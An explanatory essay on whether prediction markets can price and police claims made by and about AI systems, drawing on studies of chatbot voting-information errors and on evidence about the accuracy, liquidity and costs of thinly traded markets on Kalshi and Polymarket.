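# Can prediction markets and crowds check AI claims across thousands of thinly traded questions?

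## What would it mean for a market to police claims by and about AI?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated claim turns out to be true, and nothing if it does not. If a $1 contract trades at 70 cents, an outsider can read the price as a probability of about 70%. Anyone who thinks the real chance is higher expects to gain by buying, anyone who thinks it is lower expects to gain by selling, and their trades push the price towards a balance. The magazine Works in Progress argues for these markets on the grounds that they effectively pay people to reveal what they know. The best-known platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, list contracts on elections, geopolitics, economic statistics and a great deal of sport.

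A few economists and AI researchers want to use such markets to judge statements and whoever makes them. These could be claims by AI, meaning anything an AI system outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question about voting. They could also be claims people make about AI systems, such as that a model can do a certain task, that a company will release it by June, or that it has some safety property.

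### Two claims and their contracts

In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, asked six chatbot models about voting rules in ten US states, in English and Spanish. One question concerned Arizona, where voters whose ballot signature does not match the one on file may fix, or "cure", it after Election Day. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that five of the six models gave an outdated deadline of five business days in at least one language. For the 2026 elections Arizona allows five calendar days. Election Day was Tuesday, November 3, so the real deadline was Sunday the 8th, and a voter who relied on the chatbots' deadline of Tuesday the 10th and came on Monday was too late.

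An invented but ordinary claim about AI is that some publicly available model will score at least 90% on a named coding benchmark by the end of June 2027. Each claim might look like this as a contract, with made-up opening prices.

| | Claim by AI | Claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 if | Arizona voters have five business days to cure a signature after the November 2026 election | A publicly available model scores 90% or more on the benchmark |
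| Opening price | 85 cents | 40 cents |
| Closing date | November 2, 2026 | June 30, 2027 |
| Settlement rule | The state law in force for that election | The benchmark maintainers' own leaderboard, one attempt per problem, no web search |

Settlement, which the platforms call resolution, means deciding the answer and paying the winners. The benchmark contract is a familiar kind of bet, on an answer that nobody knows yet but that will be public by July 2027. The Arizona contract is more unusual because the statement was already false when the chatbots made it, and no future event will reveal that. Somebody has to look up the law, and the closing date is just the day by which somebody promises to do so. Harper and Bambauer (2026), in *Truth Markets and Their Discontents*, call markets for bets on what is already the case "retrodiction markets."

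Many claims about AI fit neither column. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets* that an ordinary prediction market needs an outside answer that arrives at a known time, and that "which model is better at this task?" has no such answer. Someone must first build the test, which is most of the work of answering the question. Who should decide such questions, and how, is a separate problem.

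### What a price is worth

On many platforms people trade through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and to sell. Suppose the book for the Arizona contract has offers to buy 20 contracts at 80 cents and 30 at 60 cents, and an offer to sell 10 at 90 cents. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, which here is 10 cents.

An election lawyer who has read the new law knows that the contract will pay nothing. She sells 20 contracts at 80 cents and 30 at 60 cents. For each one, she must set aside the rest of the dollar in case she is wrong, or $16 in all. No buyers are left after that, so the last trade stays at 60 cents even though the statement is plainly false. At settlement she collects $50, for a profit of $34.

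The lawyer's sales in this example added to the market's volume, the total that people have traded. They also used up its liquidity, which is how much someone can buy or sell now without moving the price much. A contract can therefore have a long history of volume but no current offers to buy or sell. A market with little liquidity and few active traders is called a thin market. One remedy is a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell so that others can trade at once. But somebody has to fund its losses to informed traders like the lawyer, whose bets tend to move the price towards the eventual answer.

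A headline market covers a widely followed question, and a niche market covers a narrow one that few people follow. There are several ways to measure how good niche prices are, and they can give conflicting results. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. In a well-calibrated market, about 70% of the things priced at 70% happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate what turns out true from what turns out false. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

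Suppose two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, each estimate the probability that each of five chatbot answers is true. Four of the answers are true and one is false.

| Answer | Outcome | Ana | Squared gap | Ben | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | True | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | True | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | True | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
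| 5 | False | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Mean | | | **0.16** | | **0.16** |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, since she said 80% five times and was right four times, but her forecasts don't show which answer to distrust. Ben is poorly calibrated, since everything he put at 60% came true, yet he rated the one false answer lower than the rest. Their Brier scores are identical, but their AUCs differ. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Ana's is 0.5, the same as guessing, and Ben's is a perfect 1. (Five forecasts are far too few to judge a real forecaster by.) Ben's fault is also easier to fix, because someone who has seen enough of his record can learn to read his 60% as "almost certainly true". Studying Ana's record wouldn't help anyone pick out her false answer, because she gave all five the same rating.

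Ana is a real danger for this scheme because errors in chatbot answers are common enough to matter, but rare enough that she can score well without spotting them. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 12% of the English answers to ordinary voter questions outdated or inaccurate. They chose their ten states partly for recent changes in the law, so the national rate may well be lower. A trader who priced every answer in their study at 88 cents would be calibrated and would score about 0.106, less than half of what 50% guesses would get, without providing any information specific to Arizona.

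### From forecasting to policing

To police claims, a market needs a price on the particular claim, some consequence for whoever made it, and a reader who sees the price and acts on it. A good forecast of whether the claim is true is not enough. If the Arizona contract had traded at 3 cents on a website that no Arizona voter visits, the voter would still have turned up on Monday and the chatbot would have kept repeating the error. Existing proposals focus on different parts of what policing requires.

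In *News Error Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines news text coloured by the chance that a judge who checked it would find it in error. He takes 1 to 2% as the usual error rate for a claim in a news text. A claim would turn pink above 5% and red above 25%, light green below 0.5% and full green below 0.1%. By those thresholds, the average chatbot answer on voting rules, with a 12% error rate, would be pink. The average answer about Ohio, where de la Fuente and colleagues found a 28% error rate, would be red. The colours would help only if they differed from one Ohio answer to another.

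The colours come from markets that people pay to open, each on whether a given kind of judge will find a given claim wrong. The fee funds an automated market maker that starts thin and tends to thicken as people trade. A cheap first round of judging either settles the matter, sends it to a longer and more expensive round, or declares that this kind of judge cannot decide it, in which case the market pays those who bet on that outcome. A tax on the stakes pays the judges. If the tax raises too little, Hanson would gamble the stakes. For example, if judging costs $200 and the market's judging budget holds $50, a lottery gives a one-in-four chance of multiplying everybody's holdings by four, and otherwise wipes them out and restarts the market at its last price. Small markets therefore reach a judge only sometimes, but the lottery doesn't change a trader's expected winnings.

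Authors face consequences through what Hanson calls "truth bonds", which are large standing offers by an author or editor to sell error contracts at just under one of the thresholds. Suppose a chatbot company offered 10,000 contracts on its Arizona answer at 4.9 cents each. The election lawyer could buy them all for $490 and collect $10,000, less the judging tax, which is much more than the $34 reward. A confident claimant can thus supply the liquidity that a niche market otherwise lacks, but only by volunteering to post the offer.

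An earlier proposal of Hanson's, *News Accuracy Bonds*, doesn't require a market. A publisher promises a sum to anyone who proves an article false before an independent judge. The challenger pays the judging fee and gets back twice that amount if the challenge succeeds. Prediction markets on which articles will lead to a payout are an optional addition. The economist Marshall Van Alstyne has a similar proposal, the "truth bounty", which the think tank AEI describes. In it, speakers put money in escrow to back their claims.

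Hanson acknowledges that publishers have long been free to offer such bonds and that hardly any have. He considers whether bonds would remind readers how often newspapers err, or whether readers simply do not care much about accuracy. Harper and Bambauer think this weak demand is the biggest obstacle to all these schemes. Hanson hopes readers might come to value accuracy marks as a sign of prestige. This pessimism about demand may not fully apply to chatbots. Unlike someone reading political news for entertainment, the Arizona voter wants her ballot counted, and a wrong date harms her directly.

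For AI in particular, the fullest treatment of who should judge is *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021). It argues that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Certification bodies would assess whole systems, and adjudication bodies would rule on individual statements after a complaint. Penalties would come from an institution. Prediction markets have a modest role, described mostly in a footnote. AI systems and evaluators could both treat one central, subsidised market as a trusted source, with evaluators continually writing new questions for it. Judges would use the market's prices as evidence, and a sharp move would be a reason to reopen an old ruling.

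The judge could still be unreliable. Under the forum post *Truthful AI*, which carries the paper's summary, one commenter objected that fact-checkers already have a poor record because they have so much discretion. As an example, the commenter noted that PolitiFact rated a sweeping statement by Donald Trump about guns at the Capitol riot false, but rated a sweeping statement by Joe Biden about vaccinated people spreading the coronavirus half true. A reply defended some difference in the ratings because Trump had said "whatsoever", and called for more precise rules about what an ambiguous sentence means. The commenters then disagreed about the word "cannot", which suggests that such rules would take time to write.

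Markets on leaders' claims aim at a softer consequence, which is public doubt. Education Next's *Injecting Truth Serum into Education Policy* suggests an "Edumarket", where people who follow schools closely could bet on how an initiative will turn out when a governor, superintendent or big donor announces it. According to the article, nobody now has the standing to tell such people that their idea will probably fail. A low price would at least make that doubt visible early. The same kind of market could cover an AI company head's promise to deliver a capability by a certain date. This is the easiest of these proposals to imagine working, because such promises are few and many people follow them.

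### Too many questions

AI systems make many claims about politics alone. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that US election rules vary across all 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that details such as deadlines and polling places change with every election cycle. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states. The 150 correct answers had to be compiled by hand, and seven analysts coded the 1,800 responses from six models in two languages. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that covered an address in every US county and produced more than 3,000 guides, each with its own list of races and candidates. One guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Outside these tests, a study for a Democratic-aligned public relations firm put the number of political questions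 to chatbots at 650,000 a week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*.

A market can group repeated errors instead of listing every utterance. One contract on the Arizona deadline covers every chatbot that repeats the mistake, as five of the six models did. But grouping only works on errors that someone can state as a sentence, and another 16% of the English answers in the same study were unclear or left out something the voter needed. For example, Utah asks for a four-digit identifier on mail ballots but uses the signature if the identifier is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature fallback, but only 4 of 36 responses to three broader questions about voting by mail did. A contract on the direct question would have traded near its maximum price, even though most answers to the broader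 questions left out the fallback.

A market isn't worth opening for a single question that a lawyer can look up in ten minutes. Markets become attractive when there are too many claims to look up, or when looking them up is expensive, and in both cases they need traders who will attend to dull questions for small sums. Prediction markets already attract plenty of money. Their monthly volume had reached the billions by January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026), but sport made up 81% of it on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, and one week's market on how often Elon Musk would tweet had drawn $686,000. The same traders seem unlikely to turn to questions about signature cures.

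Most claims by AI are niche, and markets on niche claims are thin. Whether these markets price claims worse than headline markets do is an empirical question, but even if they do, they could still help police claims that few people are watching. Without a niche price, the Arizona voter has only the chatbot's answer and, if she is unusually well informed, the knowledge that about one such answer in eight is wrong. A rough price would improve on that if it tended to be lower on the wrong answers, but a price of 88 cents on every answer would not, however well calibrated it was.

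## Are niche markets priced less accurately than headline ones?

The best direct evidence that niche prices are worse comes from the US elections of November 2024, when Kalshi ran markets on contests from the presidency down to individual House districts. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with forecasts from poll-based statistical models, including those of The Economist and FiveThirtyEight. For each contest, they computed the Brier score of the price against the certified result on every day the contract traded, then averaged the scores.

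| Contests | Traded on Kalshi | Kalshi | FiveThirtyEight | The Economist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency, national | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 | 0.252 |
| Presidency, 56 state and district contracts | $47.5 million | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.046 |
| Senate, 19 races | $10.1 million | 0.090 | 0.094 | 0.108 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 | none |
| House, 24 districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 | none |

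Kalshi beat both models in the contests that drew millions of dollars, and lost to FiveThirtyEight in those that drew less than half a million. It did better than FiveThirtyEight in only four of the 24 districts. Its average score there was barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%, and FiveThirtyEight's score suggests that better forecasts were possible. Crane and Strumpf also calculated the return from buying one contract a day, at Kalshi's price, on whichever side FiveThirtyEight favoured. A trader following this rule would have made 58 cents per dollar staked in the districts, before fees, but lost 92 cents per dollar on the national race.

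Crane and Strumpf attribute the difference to incentives, since skilled traders have little reason to study a market with little money in it. But they note in a footnote that the House sample is too small to tell a thin-market effect from a bad week. Kalshi opened the district contracts on October 31, six days before the vote, so the markets were new as well as thinly traded. All 24 districts also voted on the same day, so one misjudgement of the national mood could have made many of the prices wrong at once. The problem was probably not specific to Kalshi, because Polymarket's prices on 16 of the districts were about as bad, at 0.229 against Kalshi's 0.223 for the same districts and days.

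The success at the top of the table is weak evidence too, because the national race had only one outcome. Kalshi's price for Donald Trump averaged about 57% over the last month while the models stayed close to 50%, and Trump won. If Kamala Harris had won, the same prices would have scored about 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50%. The 19 Senate races are a better test of the busier markets, and Kalshi beat FiveThirtyEight by 0.004 on those.

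*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sethi, Seager and colleagues, offers similar evidence from the same elections. It compared three statistical models with a prediction market, and according to Crane and Strumpf's summary, some of the models beat the market in the less visible races. This evidence still covers only one election year and one kind of question.

### Difficulty gets in the way

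Kalshi's own scores show why comparing averages for niche and headline markets can't settle the question. Its state contracts drew less than a third of the money that the national race did, yet their Brier score was more than four times better. Most states were never in doubt, which made their contracts easy to price, so the better score doesn't mean that traders understood individual states better than the country as a whole.

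If an event's true chance is p, even a perfect forecaster who says exactly p should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin flip. If a neglected contract trades at 90 cents when the true chance is 97%, its price is off by seven percentage points, but its expected score is only 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.81, or about 0.034. The mispriced contract on the easy question therefore gets a much lower, and so better, raw score than the perfect forecast on the hard one.

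Close contests attract attention, so popular questions tend to have probabilities nearer 50% than a random question. Some niche questions are near-certainties, while others, such as whether a candidate will say a particular word in a speech, are close to pure chance. Calibration can also mislead when prices are near 0 or 100%. If a thousand contracts trade at 2 cents and none pays out, the calibration error is only two points, although the traders may have known only that such events are rare. A fair comparison also has to use prices taken the same length of time before settlement, because a price from the day before can reflect information that nobody had three months earlier.

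These problems also affect the best-known contrary result, which seems to show that the smallest exchange was the most accurate. Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome "better than chance", against 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt limits each trader to $850 per contract, while Polymarket lets people bet millions.

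"Better than chance" most naturally means that the price was on the right side of 50 cents, which is a crude test of a probability. If ten contracts trade at 60 cents and six of them pay, the prices are perfectly calibrated, but only 60% of them count as "correct". Jack Such, who handles media relations for Kalshi, made a similar objection in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, arguing that calibration is the true way to measure accuracy. But Ana, the imaginary forecaster who put 80% on every answer and could not pick out the false one, would get a perfect score on calibration alone. Clinton replied that the paper was not really about accuracy, and that its main finding was that exchanges priced similar contracts differently and their daily price changes were largely unrelated.

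The exchanges also offered different kinds of bets. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered bets on exact winning margins and on which words would be said in speeches. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Clinton and Huang found these niche markets the least accurate. After they controlled for market type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Within each type, markets with more trading were no more accurate than those with less.

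Crane and Strumpf's figures give a reason to doubt even PredictIt's remaining lead. They compared the exchanges on contracts that both had listed, using a month of daily prices rather than only the final price. PredictIt did worse on the national race, scoring 0.219 to Kalshi's 0.185, and on Georgia and Wisconsin, scoring 0.193 to 0.182. The exchanges were nearly level on two Senate races. PredictIt's $850 cap doesn't seem to have improved accuracy on these contests, and it may have reduced accuracy on the national race.

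Clinton and Huang's finding about niche markets therefore mostly reflects the kinds of question in those markets. Perhaps nobody can predict a candidate's choice of words well, however much money is on offer. Hall and Paschal, in *Building the truth machine*, found the same unevenness across political markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices did badly on political speeches and approval polls, well on elections, and fairly well on state and local politics, which few people outside the state follow.

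Hall and Paschal add that an accurate price may itself keep a market thin, because it leaves newcomers nothing to win. They estimated how much money it would take to move the price in each listed political market by 5 cents, and judged that only 1.3% of the markets would cost enough to move for a news outlet to report their prices safely. Yet across their whole collection of markets, events priced at 70% happened about 70% of the time. If the settled markets were as thin as those now listed, and each counts equally, that good average must come almost entirely from thin markets.

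### More trading on the same question

One way around the problem of difficulty is to compare markets on the same kind of question that differ in volume. *Minimum Viable Liquidity*, a blog post by a former Kalshi market maker, does this for US consumer price inflation. Kalshi has listed separate markets for headline inflation and core inflation, which excludes food and energy, and for monthly and yearly changes. Each market is a ladder of contracts, such as "at least 0.2%" and "at least 0.3%", and the post converts each ladder's prices into a single forecast. Across 149 ladders, with volumes from 7 contracts to more than 11 million, the forecasts missed the official figure by about a tenth of a percentage point on average. Volume explained less than 1% of the variation in the size of the miss.

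The regression behind that result is too imprecise to rule out an effect of volume. It estimates that misses are about 14% smaller with ten times the volume, with a 95% confidence interval from a third smaller to 12% larger. A cut of a third for every tenfold increase would be a large effect over a range of volumes this wide. The author also dropped 28 ladders that had fewer than two contracts on one side of the official figure. This may have removed some of the worst misses, because a real surprise would land near the end of its ladder. Inflation also became calmer over the period, as the author notes, which made later forecasts easier whatever the volume.

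Even if the result is correct, it covers only thin trading in a well-studied subject. The author recalls that a handful of traders built detailed inflation models while the markets were busy, then kept using them to trade against each other when volume fell to about 12,000 contracts. Most questions worth opening a market on to check a chatbot's answer have never had a busy period in which anyone built such a model.

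A broader comparison by Schwarz in Asterisk (2026) found that higher volume went with higher accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, which were about a quarter of the sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He started from about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency prices and entertainment. Of the 13,500 left, he classed 6,797 as potentially useful to somebody other than a bettor. The pattern held on both platforms, and in the markets he considered useless as well as the useful ones. He took prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement, using the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell.

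Schwarz suggests that the busiest short markets may be on entertaining topics that attract badly informed traders, and that experts need time to arrive. Alternatively, a few wealthy traders may account for a large volume. Schwarz runs FutureSearch, which supplies AI forecasters, so he has a commercial interest in markets having weaknesses, but the finding that volume helps long markets doesn't obviously serve that interest. That finding could reflect either long-lasting questions or early prices, because only long markets have a price 90 days before they end.

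An undergraduate thesis, *Trading Volume and Forecast Accuracy in Kalshi Prediction Markets* (Smole, 2026), supports the second reading. Smole found that Kalshi's prices were typically well calibrated near expiry, but that low-volume markets were substantially worse at longer horizons. At a given distance from expiry, higher volume up to the time of the forecast was associated with greater accuracy, while higher total volume at market close was associated with lower accuracy.

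A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. In June, 500 contracts have traded on whether a bill will pass by December, and the price is 90 cents. In November the bill runs into trouble, and the news leads to another half a million trades before it fails. The June price was badly wrong when the market was thin, but a study that sorts markets by final volume would count it as an error in a heavily traded market. This mistake may explain some of the findings that accuracy stays flat or falls as volume rises.

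### Money that arrives by luck

None of these comparisons shows that adding money to a market would make its price more accurate, because people choose what to bet on. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, also found no systematic tendency for more heavily traded markets to be more accurate, and called the raw comparison hopelessly confounded. He then looked for cases where money had reached a market by chance.

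Decker used Polymarket's records to follow the same traders from one market to another. People who win a bet spend much of the winnings on other markets, mostly of the kinds they already trade. In Decker's example, two people take opposite sides of an election at even odds. One of them also bets on the weather in New York, and the other on a basketball team in Cleveland. The election result then determines whether extra money goes into weather or basketball markets, regardless of how hard it is to forecast rain.

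Some markets would still receive larger windfalls on average because their regular traders bet more heavily elsewhere. To remove this predictable part, Decker repeatedly simulated which bets won and lost, calculated each market's average windfall, and subtracted it from the actual one. The remainder is close to a random injection of cash, so he could check whether prices improved after it. Economists call this method a shift-share instrument.

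In the short run, the extra money did not change accuracy because it did not change prices. Decker describes this result as very precise, so it isn't simply due to too little data. It is good evidence that giving a market's existing traders more money achieves little once they have traded on what they know.

Decker's study is much weaker evidence about niche markets. The windfall goes to people who already bet on such questions, and it doesn't bring in anyone who knows something new. In the Arizona contract on the deadline for fixing a ballot signature, for example, a windfall would not have brought in an election lawyer. The method also cannot test markets that nobody trades, because no one in them receives a windfall. Decker thinks it possible, "even probable", that people invest in better forecasts when they expect a thicker market. A windfall doesn't create that expectation, but a subsidy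 announced in advance would.

A different kind of comparison suggests that low activity does reduce accuracy somewhat. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) reports a test in which markets run by an automated market maker were more accurate than order-book markets, especially on low-activity questions. The difficulty of those questions would not obviously favour either design. It is more likely that some of the error on quiet questions came from traders having nobody to trade with, a problem that a market's operator can address.

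### Subject matters more than volume

The largest study suggests that niche markets are priced fairly accurately. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a PNAS paper by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues on about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, the play-money site Manifold, and Metaculus, a forecasting site that uses no money. Across twelve subjects, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper, adds that forecasts become calibrated early, while information is still scarce.

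There are far fewer than a million headline questions, so most of these must be fairly obscure. If obscure prices were badly wrong in one consistent direction, the average would show it, but opposite errors would cancel out. The PNAS abstract mentions systematic over- and underestimation in some highly consequential areas. Prices can also be well calibrated without being higher for true claims than for false ones.

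Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, broke calibration down by subject and by time to settlement, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. His method starts from the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For each group of trades he fitted the line

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the price.

When a is zero and b is 1, prices match frequencies. A slope b above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For political contracts between two days and a month from settlement the slope was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents corresponded to a real frequency of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour it was 0.69, and 70 cents corresponded to about 64%. (Both conversions ignore the term a.)

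| Subject on Kalshi | Median trades per market | Average calibration error | Slope, last hour | Slope, one week to one month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 11.7 points | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| Sports | 76 | 0.8 points | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Weather | 74 | 1.6 points | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Entertainment | 60 | 2.2 points | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| Finance | 38 | 1.6 points | 0.96 | 1.42 |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 0.7 points | 0.99 | 1.09 |

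A lack of trading doesn't appear to be the main cause of poor calibration in this table. Politics had by far the largest error even though the typical political market had the most trades. Cryptocurrency had the smallest error, with the fewest trades in its typical market. A likely reason is that anyone pricing a bet on Bitcoin can start from its current price, which much larger markets have set, while political traders have polls and their own judgement.

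Political prices weren't more accurate in larger trades either. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for political trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. Polymarket showed a similar gap, but it could not be distinguished from noise once Le accounted for many trades belonging to the same market. Le offers no causal explanation for the Kalshi gap.

Time to settlement affected calibration nearly everywhere. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month out. The slope for sports, where prices were close to calibrated in the last two days, reached 1.74. Early prices are therefore the most compressed towards 50%, and Schwarz and Smole found that low volume hurts accuracy at the same distance from settlement.

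Political prices were informative despite their poor calibration. Le also measured resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well prices separate events that happen from those that don't. Politics scored 0.147 and sports 0.063. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, likewise found the most forecasting skill in politics and the least in sports. Political prices look like the forecasts of Ben, who was too timid but ranked the false answer below the true ones. Sports prices are closer to Ana's, partly because close matches are hard to predict.

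In principle a reader could correct political prices, like Ben's forecasts, by stretching them away from 50%. But Le's model did poorly at predicting the slopes of a subject he had left out of it, and he estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise. A correction learned from elections can't be applied to contracts on chatbot answers, which would first need a record of their own.

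### The quietest markets are missing

Le excluded markets with fewer than ten trades. This is reasonable for his purpose, since two or three trades give little information about a probability, but it removes the markets most relevant here. The thinly traded markets that remain carry little weight in his results, because his unit of analysis is the trade or the contract rather than the market. Half of Kalshi's 210,608 markets had 47 trades or fewer. Even at 47 trades each, that half would have supplied less than 8% of all trades.

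Le also dropped trades below 5 cents and above 95. In Hanson's scheme for colouring news text by its chance of error, everything from plain text to full green corresponds to an error price below 5 cents. Le's results don't cover that range, although prices in a market on mostly reliable statements would often fall within it.

Other studies leave out quiet markets in different ways. Clinton and Huang's figures for election eve cover active markets. Crane and Strumpf scored only days on which the Kalshi contract traded, though for the House districts that still left 139 of a possible 144. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Polymarket lists questions it expects to attract volume, and these may be easier to forecast. The data also omit markets that the platform voids or withdraws. Small exchanges can also select which questions to list. Servan-Schreiber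 (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reports a calibration error below one point over 1,141 markets, but these had drawn roughly a million trades, an average of nearly 900 each.

As a result, the markets this literature calls thin are often fairly heavily traded compared with a contract on a chatbot's answer. The House districts, the thinnest markets in Crane and Strumpf's analysis, averaged almost $10,000 each, while the lawyer in the invented Arizona market had to set aside only $16 to buy every mispriced contract on offer. Schwarz describes Kalshi's early markets on COVID numbers, which averaged $8,000, as too small to be credible and says they had several big misses. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, and they did. A single miss like this proves little, because about one in every 33 events priced at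 3% should happen.

When a market has too little trading, it isn't clear which price to score. Hall and Paschal found that the gap between buying and selling offers in political markets typically exceeds 20% of the midpoint. If the best offer to buy is 45 cents and the best offer to sell is 55, a study that uses the last trade could record either price, depending on whether the last trader sold or bought. After the lawyer's sales in Arizona, there were no offers to buy and therefore no midpoint, and the last trade was at 60 cents, for a statement that was false. Most studies would have excluded that market, but a voter looking at the website would have seen the 60-cent price.

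### What "less accurate" can safely mean

The claim that niche markets are priced less accurately is safest for early prices. Months before settlement, a price based on few people's trades is less reliable than one based on many people's trades on a similar question. Schwarz and Smole both found this, using different methods and partly overlapping data, and Le's results show that early prices need the most correction anyway. Nobody has shown how much less accurate prices are in a market with only a handful of trades.

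Low volume alone is a poor reason to dismiss a price in the last days before settlement. A better guide is whether traders had solid information, as they do for inflation or Bitcoin. A price's usefulness also depends on what other forecasts are available. In the House districts, a published model was more accurate than Kalshi's prices. Most narrow questions have no such model, so even a mediocre price could be the best number available.

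Applying these findings to AI claims takes some guesswork, because the studies cover events that had not yet happened. On a question like the Arizona deadline, forecasting skill would hardly matter. The accuracy of the price would depend almost entirely on whether someone who had read the law, or was willing to look it up, thought trading was worth the effort.

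## What does it cost to get a niche question priced well?

Researching a question costs a trader about the same whether she can win $500 or $5 million. Suppose $50 of research, or ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, shows that a contract is worth 10 cents more than its price. If she can buy 5,000 contracts before the price rises that much, she expects to make $500, and the research is well worth doing. If she can buy only 50, she expects to make $5, and it isn't.

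Most markets are nearer the second case. The median Kalshi market has 47 trades, and Le puts the median trade at 40 contracts. Such a market would turn over 1,880 contracts, and someone who bought the right side of every one at 3 cents below its true value would make $56. Combining two medians gives only a rough picture, but it suggests that even a trader who profited from every contract in a typical market could barely pay for ten minutes of a lawyer's time.

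### What comes off the profit

*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) shows Kalshi's order book for an inflation contract in May 2025, six days before the official figure came out. The contract paid $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. The best price for a buyer was 32 cents, but only 105 contracts were on offer at that price, and about 10,100 more at 33 cents. Suppose a trader researched the question and put the chance at 35%. If she bought all of these contracts, she would stake about $3,370 and expect to make $205 before fees. Kalshi's fee in the period studied was 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract, where P is the price in dollars. Her fees would come to about $158, leaving an expected profit of about $47.

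Instead of accepting someone else's price, she could post her own offer and wait. Kalshi calls people who post offers makers and people who accept them takers, and until April 2025 it charged only takers. But *Issues In Information Market Design* explains why waiting is risky. When news arrives, other traders will immediately accept a standing offer that has become a bad deal for the person who posted it and ignore one that has become a good deal. Traders therefore prefer to post offers where they expect a quick response. In a quiet market, few people post offers, and the last traded price can be weeks old. Even in the inflation market, Kalshi's page showed 28%, the price of the last trade, when nobody could buy below 32 cents.

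Traders also bear the cost of having money tied up until settlement. Suppose a contract that settles in a year trades at 3 cents, and a trader is certain it will pay nothing. To bet against it, she must set aside 97 cents to earn 3, a return of 3.1%. If she can earn more than that elsewhere without risk, she will leave the price wrong. To address this, Polymarket pays interest on eligible positions in certain long-dated markets, such as the one on the 2028 presidential winner. The rate in July 2026 was 3.25% a year, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026). The problem affects contracts on what AI models will be able to do in two years, but not questions that close within days.

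### Long shots cost too much

Prices near zero also tend to be too high for another reason. Bürgi and colleagues collected more than 300,000 prices from Kalshi contracts between 2021 and April 2025, all from the last ten days before the market closed. On average, people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this the favourite–longshot bias. The error in the price can be small even when the percentage loss is large. If contracts priced at 5 cents win 3% of the time, the price is off by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40% of their stakes before fees.

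This bias matters for checking claims because a contract on an error in a mostly reliable source is a long shot. In Hanson's scheme for colouring news text, a claim turns pink when its error price passes 5 cents. If a 5-cent price corresponds to a 3% chance of error, many claims will look more doubtful than they are. Traders have little reason to remove the bias, because makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned only 2.6% on average, which is little money in a small market.

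More trading doesn't seem to remove the bias either. When Bürgi and colleagues sorted contracts into five groups by volume, they found the bias in every group. It was strongest in the group with the least volume and showed no clear trend across the other four. They had already dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of volume or a final spread wider than 20 cents, so this comparison also leaves out the quietest markets. Their model can reproduce the pattern if traders disagree modestly and slightly overstate small chances.

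### Who pays the people who know

Traders in an ordinary prediction market can only win what other traders lose. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, points out that rational people who care only about money should therefore refuse to bet with each other, even when they have private information. Real markets depend on people who bet for fun, or who overrate their own judgement. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* explains that these people's bets can push a price away from the truth, but that without their losses nobody would earn enough to make research worthwhile.

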